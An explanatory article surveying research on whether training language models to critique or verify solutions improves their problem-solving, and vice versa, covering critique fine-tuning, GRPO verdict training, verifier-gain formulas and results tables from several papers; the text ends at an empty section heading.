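# Transfer between critique training and problem-solving ability in language models

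## What transfer between critique and solving means, and how it is measured

Developers can further train a language model to solve problems or to critique existing solutions, which means judging them. Transfer is the change that training on one of these tasks causes in the model's ability at the other. Most of the experiments use mathematics or code, where a program can check the answers.

Transfer matters in practice because developers use models to grade and filter other models' answers, and some methods use those grades as the training reward. If learning to judge improves solving, developers can also train solvers on data made for judges. If learning to solve barely changes judgment, a model can learn to answer harder problems without getting better at telling which of its answers are wrong.

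### One problem, three tasks

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) includes a word problem that helps distinguish critique from solving. Tim replaces a cable package that costs 60 dollars a month with Netflix, Hulu and Disney Plus. Each service normally costs 10 dollars a month, but Hulu and Disney Plus are 20% off as a bundle. The bundle costs 16 dollars and all three services cost 26, so he saves 34 dollars a month. A model that attempted the problem priced the bundle at 8 dollars, as if 10 dollars bought both services, and arrived at 42.

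Solving means producing a solution from the problem statement alone. Verification means judging whether a given solution is correct. For the answer 42, the right output is the single word "incorrect". A critique is a written assessment of the solution. A good critique here would point to the price of the bundle, explain that the 10 dollars applied to each service, replace 8 with 16, and conclude that the answer is incorrect. A critique therefore includes verification, and it may also include most of a correct solution. Self-verification means a model judging its own solutions.

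A generative verifier is a language model that checks solutions by writing text. Zhang and colleagues trained one that wrote a critique of this kind. Averaged over several critiques, its probability that the answer 42 was correct was 0.0015. A conventional verifier, which returns only a score, gave the same solution 0.999.

Critique training is any training whose target is a critique, a verdict or a preference between solutions. Critique-to-solving transfer is the change in solving ability that this training causes, and solving-to-critique transfer is the change in critique or verification ability that training to solve causes. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 models and found that better solvers were generally better verifiers, though the strength of the correlation depended on how hard the problems were. Those models also differ in size and training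 data, so the correlation does not establish how training a model on only one of the two tasks would affect its ability at the other.

### How the training works

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes a model more likely to reproduce given target texts. For an input $x$ and a target $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training lowers the loss

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

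averaged over the training examples. Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with its adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to the next token after the input and the earlier part of the target. In solving training $x$ is the problem and $y$ a correct solution. In critique fine-tuning, the supervised form of critique training, $x$ is the problem together with a possibly wrong solution, and $y$ is a critique. A stronger model, the teacher, often writes these targets.

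Reinforcement learning works on the model's own outputs. The model writes an answer, a reward scores it, and training makes well-scored answers more probable. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for the case where an automatic check, such as matching a known answer, takes the place of a learned reward model. The usual algorithm in the experiments on transfer is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the model samples a group of $G$ outputs with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each output receives an advantage

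$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the cable problem and two of them reach the right answer, 34. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can change the model.

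If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) also describes. This affects comparisons between solving and critique training, because the model's verdicts on a wrong solution to the same problem can still vary from sample to sample and so provide a training signal.

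GRPO needs no change for critique training. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a solving run that rewards an answer matching the reference. In its verification run, the model sees a problem and one of its own earlier solutions, and is rewarded for a verdict that matches the solution's known correctness.

### The two-by-two design

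The cleanest experiment starts with a model that has had no extra training on solving or critique. The experimenters train one copy on solving and another on critique, then test both copies and the original on both tasks. The figures below are invented.

| Model | Solving accuracy | Verification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50% | 60% |
| After critique training | 54% | 72% |
| After solving training | 58% | 61% |

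Critique training added 4 points to solving, where direct training added 8. Solving training added 1 point to verification, where direct training added 12. Relative transfer is the gain on the untrained task divided by the gain that direct training on that task gives:

$$\text{critique to solving} = \frac{54-50}{58-50} = 0.5, \qquad \text{solving to critique} = \frac{61-60}{72-60} \approx 0.08.$$

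The gain in each direction is divided by the direct gain on the same test because points on the two tests mean different things. A model that guesses verdicts at random scores 50% when half the solutions are correct, while a model that guesses numerical answers scores close to zero.

The ratio is unreliable when the gains are noisy or the denominator is small. On a test of 500 problems with one attempt at each, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 2.2 points, so the 1-point gain in the example can't be distinguished from zero, and the 4-point gain is also uncertain. More attempts per problem remove some of this noise, but they do not make up for a small set of problems. Chen and colleagues show how a small denominator affects the ratio. They report how well three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model judged solutions written by another model, before training and after each kind of training.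 Relative transfer from solving to verification, calculated from their figures, is about 0.02 for the smallest model, −0.79 for the middle one and 0.87 for the largest. The ratio for the largest model divides a transferred gain of 4.4 points by a direct gain of only 5.0, whereas the smallest model's direct gain was 16.7, so the raw gains should always be reported with the ratio.

### What the scores can and cannot reveal

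Pass@1, the simplest measure of solving, is the share of problems a model solves in one sampled attempt. Pass@N is the share it solves in at least one of N attempts. Two models can have the same pass@1 but very different pass@N. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, as does a model that solves every problem half the time. With eight attempts, the first model stays at 50%, while the second reaches $1 - 0.5^8$, or 99.6%.

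A rise in pass@1 may mean that a model finds solutions it could not find before, or only that it more reliably produces solutions it could already find. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of the most common answer among several samples but not the chance that at least one sample was correct. The paper attributes the gain to greater reliability. Critique training could improve problem-solving in either way, and pass@1 alone is not enough to distinguish them.

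Best-of-N adds a verifier, which picks one of N candidate solutions from a solver, and the score is the accuracy of the picks. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Zhang and colleagues used a trained verifier to choose among solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, and the share of problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. Every verifier they compared chose from the same candidate solutions, so the gain came entirely from selection and is not evidence that any model learned to solve problems better.

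Critique and solving are harder to separate in software agents, because an agent writes tests for its own repair and revises the repair when it fails them. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write both repairs and tests, then swapped the two roles between the trained and original models on 270 held-out software issues.

| Repairs written by | Tests written by | Issues resolved |
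|---|---|---|
| Original model | Original model | 31.9% |
| Original model | Trained model | 36.5% |
| Trained model | Original model | 38.5% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 43.0% |

Better tests added 4.6 points when the original repair writer was kept. The two contributions are almost exactly additive, although the confidence interval for their interaction runs from −2.6 to 2.4 points. The experiment does not test transfer, because the reward covered both skills. It is included here as a warning that better checking can raise even a system's single-attempt score.

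To measure verification accuracy, Zhou and colleagues report the true positive rate (TPR), the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR), the share of wrong solutions that it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. A verifier that accepts everything has a TPR of 100%, a TNR of zero and a balanced accuracy of 50%.

Two verifiers with equal balanced accuracy can still differ greatly in usefulness. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define verifier gain as the verifier's precision, meaning the share of accepted solutions that are correct, minus the solver's accuracy. For a solver with accuracy $a$,

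$$\text{gain} = \frac{a \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{a \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-a)(1-\mathrm{TNR})} - a.$$

If a solver is right half the time, a lenient verifier with a TPR of 94% and a TNR of 50% gives a precision of 65%, a gain of 15 points. A strict verifier with a TPR of 50% and a TNR of 94% gives a precision of 89%, a gain of 39 points, but it also rejects many more attempts. Both verifiers have a balanced accuracy of 72%. The formula assumes that the solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts an attempt. Lu and colleagues tested it on 144 solver-verifier pairs and found that it predicted the real improvement better with ten attempts than with three.

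Verification scores also depend on whose solutions the verifier judges. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger solvers make errors that are harder to detect. If each model in a transfer experiment judges only its own solutions, training it to solve problems also makes its verification test harder, so a flat score could hide some real improvement in verification. Having every model judge the same fixed set of solutions avoids this problem, and Mohsin and colleagues did this in their tests. Self-verification is still worth measuring separately.

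### Controls that a transfer claim needs

Measuring transfer first requires the untrained model's score, which is missing surprisingly often. In the invented example, the solving score is 54% after critique training and 58% after solving training. Without the 50% in the first row, a reader cannot tell whether critique training helped, did nothing or did harm. Chen and colleagues report untrained scores for verification, but their main comparison of solving scores includes only the two trained versions. Readers can see from it how close those versions are to each other, but they cannot compute relative transfer.

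Data and compute should match between the two runs. Chen and colleagues gave both runs 1,000 steps, the same batch size and eight outputs per prompt. But the verification run also had to generate new solutions to judge at each step, so the two runs did not use equal compute. An advantage for either run could come from extra compute unless the experimenters count all the text that each run generates.

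Critiques can also contain parts of a solution. A critique that changes 8 dollars to 16 gives the hard part of the solution to the cable problem, so SFT on it trains the model on solution steps. Zhang and colleagues showed a correct reference solution to the model that wrote their training critiques. The verifier never received the reference during training, but the critiques could include its content. A gain in solving after such training might therefore come from ordinary training on solutions. A useful comparison trains another copy of the model on the same teacher's solutions to the same problems. A stricter comparison rewards the model only for its verdict.

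Verdict labels also need to be balanced. If nine in ten training solutions are wrong, a model that always answers "incorrect" earns 90% of the reward without checking any of them. When the solutions come from the model being trained, they also shift from mostly wrong to mostly right as training proceeds. Chen and colleagues therefore put equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions in every batch.

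The result should also hold in more than one model family, because families differ in how often they check their work before critique training. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1 to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Critique training may help much more if a model rarely checks its work, so an experiment on Qwen2.5 alone, such as that of Chen and colleagues, cannot show whether a model that already checks its work would also improve.

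## Critique fine-tuning on a teacher's critiques

Critique fine-tuning (CFT) on a teacher's critiques is the simplest form of critique training, since it uses no reinforcement learning. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, found that models trained this way solved more mathematics problems than models trained on solutions, even when the same teacher wrote both. Later experiments support that result for base models from the Qwen2.5 family. The gains are smaller in most other models, and training on the same data made one model that already reasoned at length worse.

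### The original experiment

The training data comes from WebInstruct, a collection of questions and answers from educational and quiz websites. About 65% of the questions are mathematics, and the rest include business, physics and chemistry. Language models had extracted and rewritten the answers without any check on their correctness. Wang, Yue and Chen sampled 50,000 questions with their answers and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write a brief critique of each answer, ending with a verdict on whether it was correct. One question asks how mitosis, the ordinary division of cells, keeps organisms alive. The given answer states that mitosis produces eggs and sperm. GPT-4o's critique points out that these come from a different process, meiosis. It accepts the rest of the answer but concludes that the answer is wrong.

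For a question $x$, an answer $y$ and a critique $c$, training maximises

$$\log p_\theta(c \mid x, y).$$

The answer appears only in the input, so the model never learns to reproduce it. Training made one pass through the data in batches of 512, which is about 98 updates. At test time the model receives only a problem and solves it directly, a task that does not appear in the critique data.

Three comparison runs trained the same base models on solutions. The first used the original WebInstruct answers. The second used 50,000 answers that GPT-4o had judged correct. Since GPT-4o accepted only about 56% of the answers in the critique set, many of these must come from questions outside that set. The third run, the most informative, kept the critique set's questions but used GPT-4o's own answers, making it the same-teacher control described earlier. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks: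 MATH, Minerva-Math, GSM8K, OlympiadBench and the competitions AIME24 and AMC23.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | 37.4 | 20.3 |
| SFT on original answers | 35.1 | 20.2 | 16.1 |
| SFT on verified answers | 40.4 | 38.2 | 21.8 |
| SFT on GPT-4o's answers | 50.4 | 36.8 | 24.0 |
| CFT | 57.1 | 48.6 | 27.5 |

CFT beat the best SFT run by 6.7 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 10.4 on Qwen2.5-7B and 3.5 on DeepSeek-Math-7B. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, CFT raised the score by 19.3 points and the best SFT run raised it by 12.6, so the relative transfer from critique to solving is about 1.5. A ratio above 1 means that CFT improved solving more than SFT did. The ratio for Qwen2.5-7B is 14, but only because the best SFT run gained just 0.8 points on that model.

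Part of CFT's lead therefore comes from how little SFT achieved. Training on the original answers lowered all three models' scores, and even GPT-4o's answers slightly lowered Qwen2.5-7B's. Pretraining had already included a lot of mathematics, so 50,000 short worked answers may have added little. Direct training on a larger scale did better on MATH. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba's Qwen team trained from the same base model on about 2.5 million examples, scores 83.6%, against 80.2% for the CFT model. The CFT model still leads by 48.1 to 44.6 on a wider set of seven mathematics and science benchmarks.

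### Changing the critiques

Wang, Yue and Chen repeated the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one part of the recipe changed at a time.

| Training data | Average on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Standard CFT | 57.1 |
| Shorter critiques | 55.2 |
| Critiques of the model's own answers | 55.1 |
| CFT data mixed with 50,000 solutions | 54.8 |
| Critiques of MetaMathQA solutions | 53.3 |
| Critiques of NuminaMath solutions | 53.2 |
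| Critiques by GPT-4o-mini | 52.0 |
| CFT, then SFT on 50,000 solutions | 51.6 |

The run with shorter critiques tested whether CFT wins only because critiques contain more text. With critiques about as long as the SFT data, CFT still scored 4.8 points higher than a model trained with SFT on GPT-4o's answers. Critiques by GPT-4o-mini, a weaker teacher, also produced a better solver than GPT-4o's solutions did (52.0 to 50.4), although 1.6 points is a small margin for single runs. There was no run on GPT-4o-mini's own solutions, which would have been the matching control.

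The source of the critiqued answers seems to matter little. Training on critiques of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own answers worked almost as well as training on critiques of the web answers, and most of the two-point difference comes from Minerva-Math.

Adding good solutions made the result worse. The 50,000 extra solutions came from AceMath, a curated mathematics collection, and SFT on them alone gives 49.7. Mixing them with the critiques doubled the data but lowered the score by 2.3 points. Training on them after CFT removed most of CFT's advantage and left the model at 51.6, close to the score for AceMath alone. CFT may change how a model approaches a problem, and later SFT may replace that approach with the one in the new solutions, but the experiment does not test this directly.

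CFT's margin over SFT depends heavily on the quality of the solutions used for SFT. On NuminaMath, SFT on the original solutions reached 47.3, and CFT led by 5.9 points. On WebInstruct, where the original answers were poor, CFT led by 22 points. Only the WebInstruct experiment also includes SFT on the teacher's solutions, so CFT's 6.7-point lead over that baseline on this model is the only margin that separates the effect of critiques from the effect of a better source.

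### What the averages depend on

Two of the six benchmarks, AIME24 and AMC23, are very small. AIME24 has 30 problems, so each counts for 3.3 points, and CFT's lead there over SFT on GPT-4o's answers is two problems. The overall result does not depend on these two benchmarks, since leaving both out raises CFT's average lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 6.7 to 7.1 points. Leaving out Minerva-Math, where CFT scored 42.3 and SFT 25.7, lowers the average lead to 4.7 points. On GSM8K, the model scored 91.6% before fine-tuning and 90.9% after CFT.

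Wang, Yue and Chen chose which checkpoint to report by its score on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, so the MATH scores are somewhat inflated. They chose the SFT checkpoints the same way, so the comparison with SFT is less affected.

The untrained score is less reliable. *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) quotes an outside evaluation in which untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B averages 36.9 on the five benchmarks that both evaluations cover, compared with 27.0 in the CFT paper. Using the higher score as the baseline reduces CFT's gain on those benchmarks from about 23 points to about 13. The trained models might also score higher under the outside setup, so 13 is not a corrected estimate. Still, a base model can lose many points by failing to stop or by stating its answer in an unexpected form, and any fine-tuning, not just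 CFT, may fix that. CFT's lead over SFT does not depend on the untrained score.

Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, tested the released CFT model and obtained an average of 48.9 on five benchmarks, close to the 50.2 reported in the original paper.

Wang, Yue and Chen inspected 50 of the critiques and found inaccuracies in about 20%. In one case GPT-4o approved the roots of a quadratic equation after a faulty simplification, and in another it rejected a sound explanation for lacking detail. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be between about 11% and 33%. Training on these critiques still worked, which suggests that the verdicts need not be very reliable, but the drop with GPT-4o-mini as teacher suggests that their quality still matters.

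The compute comparison is the weakest part of the paper. CFT used 8 GPU-hours and averaged 50.2 on five benchmarks. SimpleRL, an open reinforcement learning project on the same base model, used 1,152 GPU-hours and averaged 48.9, or 50.9 in a version that began with distillation. CFT's figure covers one hour of training on eight GPUs but excludes the compute GPT-4o used to write 50,000 critiques. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues report that their own method took about 40 GPU-hours to generate critiques and refined answers for 100,000 examples, plus 8 for training. If CFT's teacher used about as much compute, the advantage over reinforcement learning would be roughly 24 to 1 instead of 144 to 1. That is still large, but this kind of reinforcement learning doesn't need a stronger model to imitate.

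### Whether the model learned to critique

Wang, Yue and Chen tested how well the trained model solves problems but report no test of how well it judges unseen solutions, so the verification column of the two-by-two design is empty. CFT may therefore have improved solving without improving critique much, and the only related evidence in the paper supports this possibility.

Letting the CFT model check its own work at test time did not help. In one version, the model solved a problem, criticised its solution and corrected it within a single output. In the other, it judged its solution in a separate step and started again if it judged the solution incorrect, for up to eight attempts. The best result on MATH with either method was 77.9%, against 80.2% for solving directly.

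Part of that drop comes from randomness in the model's output rather than from self-critique. The 80.2% was measured without randomness, but repeated attempts need some to differ from each other. At equal settings, the separate judging step changed MATH accuracy as follows.

| Sampling temperature | Direct solving | Separate judging step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 77.9% |
| 0.3 | 77.5% | 75.8% |
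| 0.6 | 75.2% | 74.6% |

The losses are between 0.6 and 1.7 points, small enough to be noise. The lack of any gain is more informative. Under the formula for verifier gain given earlier, a verifier helps a solver that keeps trying if the verifier accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. The CFT model was trained on 50,000 critiques, but its verdicts on its own solutions apparently did not help it.

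One failure shows how erratic the critiques were. A girl has four bowls and four glasses in matching colours, and the question is how many pairings of a bowl and a glass are possible. The problem gives a blue bowl with a yellow glass as an example. The model approved a solution that allowed only matching colours and counted a single pairing, but rejected one that reached the correct answer, 16.

### Six hundred critiques of one problem

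If CFT mainly taught facts and methods, it would need many different problems. Wang, Nie and colleagues tested this by using a single problem, in which the pressure of wind on a sail varies with the area of the sail and the cube of the wind speed. A wind of 8 miles an hour puts 4 pounds of pressure on 2 square feet, and the task is to find the wind speed that puts 32 pounds on 4 square feet. Ten open models each wrote ten solutions. Seven proprietary models, including versions of Claude and GPT, then each critiqued all 100, and 600 critiques remained after filtering.

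The main control was trained on 600 correct solutions to the same problem, written by the same seven teachers. Another control was trained with ordinary SFT on about 41,000 problems. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks, with repeated runs on the three smallest. The reinforcement learning results come from earlier work that trained models on one problem.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
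|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1 | 27.3 | 27.1 | 17.5 |
| SFT, one problem | 18.5 | 22.9 | 24.6 | 15.4 |
| SFT, about 41,000 problems | 22.2 | 28.9 | 25.8 | 16.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, one problem | 33.8 | 40.2 | – | 19.0 |
| CFT, one problem | 32.8 | 42.2 | 36.0 | 21.7 |

A problem about sails cannot teach a model the geometry, algebra and number theory that these benchmarks cover, so most of the gain must come from drawing out ability that the models already had. The similar gain from reinforcement learning on one problem supports this, and Wang, Nie and colleagues describe their method in the same terms. They also cite findings that even random rewards considerably raise the scores of Qwen2.5-Math models, but not those of Llama and OLMo models. A large gain on Qwen2.5-Math is therefore weak evidence that the content of the training data helped. The Llama model's gain of 4.2 points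 is much smaller but more convincing. Neither this paper nor the original CFT paper reports pass@N for CFT, which would test more directly whether CFT adds new ability.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.2 when the 100 solutions came from ten sources, but only 37.6 or 38.7 when they all came from one model, depending on which model wrote them. The average also varied with the choice of problem, from 36.3 to 42.2 across four problems. The sail problem gave the best result, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own attempts at it earned about half the available marks. A problem that is too easy or too hard gives the teachers a less even mix of right and wrong solutions to critique. SFT on one problem lacks this variety, since 600 correct solutions to the same problem largely repeat each other. It lowered every model's score, so it is a poor measure of what models could learn from the same teachers' solutions to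 many problems.

Accuracy again seems to have mattered less. In the paper's sample training example, the solution to the sail problem gives 12 miles an hour, and the critique approves it. The correct answer is the cube root of 2,048, about 12.7. The critique's check gives the pressure at 12 miles an hour as 32 pounds, although its own numbers work out to 27.

Three logic tasks from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tests, show the same broad effect. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on critiques of one problem about causes raised its score on such problems from 24.0% to 41.5%, while SFT on one problem raised it to 27.5%. On a task about resolving ambiguous pronouns, the model scored 24.2% after training on a pronoun problem and 28.3% after training on a time arithmetic problem. The unrelated problem helped at least as much as the relevant one, so the model probably learned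 something general, such as working through a question before answering or putting the answer in the required form.

### Models that already check their work

Most of these experiments started from Qwen2.5 models, which Lu and colleagues found rarely check their work. Wang, Nie and colleagues mention mixed results on strong reasoning models but give no figures.

In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to write long chains of reasoning, on the original CFT data. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 55.6% to 44.8%. The most likely cause is that GPT-4o's critiques are short, so training on them pulls the model away from the long reasoning its score depends on.

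Their own method, self-critique fine-tuning, avoids this by having the model write its own critiques at full length. The model solves a problem and then critiques its solution. A filter with access to the correct answer keeps an example only if the critique is correct, whether or not the solution is. For a wrong solution, the critique must find the mistake and reach the correct answer. The control, self-distillation, trains on an equal number of the model's own correct solutions. The averages below cover AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, with 16 attempts at each problem.

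| Model | Before | After training on own solutions | After training on own critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.0 | 41.7 | 42.5 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 47.2 | 46.1 | 47.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.5 | 59.1 | 61.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68.1 | 68.6 | 69.8 |

Training on critiques beat training on solutions in all four models, but by only 0.8 to 2.6 points. No stronger model took part, so a teacher's knowledge cannot explain the difference. The two datasets may also differ in difficulty, because the critique data can include problems that the model failed at first, while self-distillation keeps only problems that it solved outright.

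Wang, Song and colleagues also repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. On AIME 2024, the 7B model reached 59.2% after training on R1's solutions and 60.2% after training on R1's critiques. A one-point lead is negligible on a test of 30 problems, whereas Wang, Yue and Chen found a lead of 6.7 points with GPT-4o. Critiques seem to add little when the solutions are themselves long pieces of reasoning that include checks.

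Unlike the original CFT paper, this one measures critique. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved 23.3% of AIME 2024, and each version of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B then criticised and corrected those solutions once. Accuracy fell to 20.0% with the critic before training, and rose to 33.3% with the critic trained on its own critiques and 40.0% with the one trained on R1's. Critique therefore improved along with solving, though on 30 problems the rise from 20.0% to 33.3% is only four problems. The accuracy after correction is also still surprisingly low, since the critic solved 55.6% of the same problems on its own even before this training. It would have done better if it had ignored the given solution and started afresh, and some of its improvement may come from doing so more often.

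The paper's other measure of critique, the effective reflection ratio, is weaker evidence. It is the share of reflective phrases, such as those that introduce a check, that occur in correct responses. The ratio rose from 0.38 to 0.43 in the 7B model, but it rises whenever a model answers more problems correctly, even if its checks are no better.

*Double-Checker* (2025) trains similar long-reasoning models on targets that join a critique to a revised solution whenever the original answer was wrong. This format suits its purpose of repeated revision at test time, but it also means that a gain in solving could come from the revised solutions instead of the critiques.

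### CFT on other model families

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues carried out the most extensive retraining of CFT, comparing it with their own method, critique-guided distillation (CGD), on 100,000 WebInstruct questions. They argue that a model trained to write critiques drifts away from the form of an ordinary answer and loses general skills. The table gives averages on five mathematics benchmarks. The average for untrained S1.1-3B is recalculated from its five scores because the printed figure of 35.4 does not match them.

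| Model | Untrained | SFT on teacher's solutions | CFT | CGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.3 | 43.7 | 41.5 | 46.9 |
| S1.1-3B | 39.7 | 41.7 | 38.9 | 46.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 26.2 | – | 28.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 30.5 | – | 31.1 | 33.9 |

CFT changed these models' scores by between −0.8 and +2.0 points, and training on the teacher's solutions did better wherever it was tried. The original GPT-4o critiques helped the Llama model somewhat more, raising its score by 2.2 points to 43.5. The same data had added about 21 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same five benchmarks.

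The model family is only one possible reason. All four models had already been instruction-tuned or trained on reasoning, whereas Wang, Yue and Chen started from base models. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues also used batches of 64 and a learning rate a fifth as large, so they made about 1,560 small updates instead of 98 larger ones. When they raised the learning rate to the original value, CFT lost 9.2 points and CGD lost 2.6. The questions mattered too. On MetaMathQA, a collection of mathematics problems, CFT brought the same Llama model to 45.5 and beat SFT on the teacher's solutions by 2.1 points. These experiments therefore show that CFT's large gains on Qwen2.5 do not carry over reliably to other models, but not that CFT fails on them.

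The two papers also report different side effects. Wang, Yue and Chen found that CFT raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 26.6% to 33.5%. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues found that training on the GPT-4o critiques lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on the same test from 76.9% to 55.6%. The models' starting points explain much of the difference. The Qwen model had no instruction tuning and little of this skill to lose, whereas the Llama model already followed instructions well, and training on 50,000 examples in a single format damaged that ability. The Llama model's coding score hardly changed, going from 59.7% to 60.3%, so the damage did not extend to all its skills.

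### Critiques in the input instead of the target

CGD turns CFT around. The student model answers a question, and the teacher criticises the answer and writes a refined one. The training input consists of the question $x$, the student's answer $y'$ and the critique $c$, and the target is the refined answer $\hat{y}$:

$$L = -\log p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x, y', c).$$

At test time the model sees only the question. CGD trains the model to write solutions, so it is not critique training in the sense used here. It does show how much critiques can help a solver that never learns to write them.

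In the table above, CGD beats CFT by 2.8 to 7.2 points. It also kept the Llama model's IFEval score at 76.1%. The two methods are much closer on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where CFT is strongest. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as teacher, CGD averaged 50.4, against 48.9 for the released CFT model. That lead amounts to two problems on AMC23 and one on AIME24. With a weaker teacher, S1.1-32B, CGD averaged 49.0. The printed CFT average for that teacher is 46.9, but the five scores in its row average 42.2, so CFT depended more on the teacher than the paper's summary suggests.

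To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trained on about 10,000 problems and varied only the critiques, keeping the answers and targets the same. Scores are averages of three runs.

| Critique in the training input | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the student's actual error | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 |
| Taken from another problem | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 |
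| The same general remark every time | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 |

Relevant critiques gave the best results on all three tests, and misleading ones did worse than an empty remark. Relevant critiques beat general ones by only 1.5 points on MATH-500, and the larger differences are on tests of 30 or 40 problems. But the targets were the same throughout, so any real difference must come from the critiques. A critique can help a model learn to solve problems even when it appears only in the model's input.

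### Critiques of an agent's actions

The cleanest comparison between critiques and corrections as training targets comes from a study of software agents rather than mathematics. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had four models carry out customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, and shopping tasks in a simulated online store. An expert model, Gemma 4 31B, then reviewed every step and, for each wrong one, wrote a critique and the action the agent should have taken.

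One version of the training kept the wrong step in the input and used only the corrected action as the target. Another kept the same input but used only the critique as the target. Both versions used the same agent attempts and the same steps marked as wrong. At test time the agents worked without critiques, as in CFT.

| Tasks and model | Untrained | Corrections only | Critiques only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
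| Service, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 37.0 | 42.6 | 46.6 |
| Service, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 49.3 | 53.2 | 52.1 |
| Service, Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 67.0 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| Service, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 57.6 | 59.3 | 60.3 |
| Shopping, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 55.9 | 60.3 | 65.3 |
| Shopping, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 62.6 |
| Shopping, Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| Shopping, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 37.1 | 54.8 | 58.9 |

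Training on critiques beat training on corrections in all eight settings, by 5.0 points on average. The gain in one setting was 17.7 points, and without it the average is 3.1. Gemma 4 31B improved from critiques it wrote itself, so the benefit did not always need a stronger model. None of the models is from the Qwen family, which makes this the best evidence that critique targets can help outside that family. The evidence is not fully independent of the work on CGD, since both groups are at Capital One and share a co-author.

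The setup has limited implications for CFT because the expert could see the reference actions and the criteria for success, which the agents never saw. When the expert lacked this information, the version trained on both critiques and corrections scored 7.5 points lower on the service tasks, averaged across the three smaller models. An expert who sees the right action can also describe it in a critique, so agents trained on "critiques only" may still have received corrections.

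The training also included the agents' own correct steps, at a tenth of the normal weight. These steps are ordinary examples of doing the task, which CFT lacks, and Zeng and colleagues found that including them helped. The steps may also have kept the agents from writing critiques when they should act, a problem that Kapusuzoglu and colleagues attribute to CFT. Wang, Yue and Chen, however, found that adding solutions weakened CFT. Unlike the agents' steps, those solutions came from an outside collection and had the same weight as the critiques.

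## Reinforcement learning on correctness verdicts alone

A teacher's critique can contain parts of a solution, so the gains from critique fine-tuning may come from those parts as much as from practice at judging. A verdict reveals only whether an answer is right. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models on verdicts alone, and used the same algorithm and number of steps to train other copies to solve the same problems. They conclude that learning to verify improves solving, but that learning to solve does not improve verification.

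The results support only part of this conclusion. Models trained on verdicts solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them. But the main comparison leaves out the untrained models, and other scores suggest that neither kind of training improved solving much. The smallest model probably gained two or three points from verdict training, and the two larger ones may have gained nothing. The second half of the conclusion also doesn't hold for the largest model, which became a clearly better verifier when trained to solve.

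### How the verdict reward works

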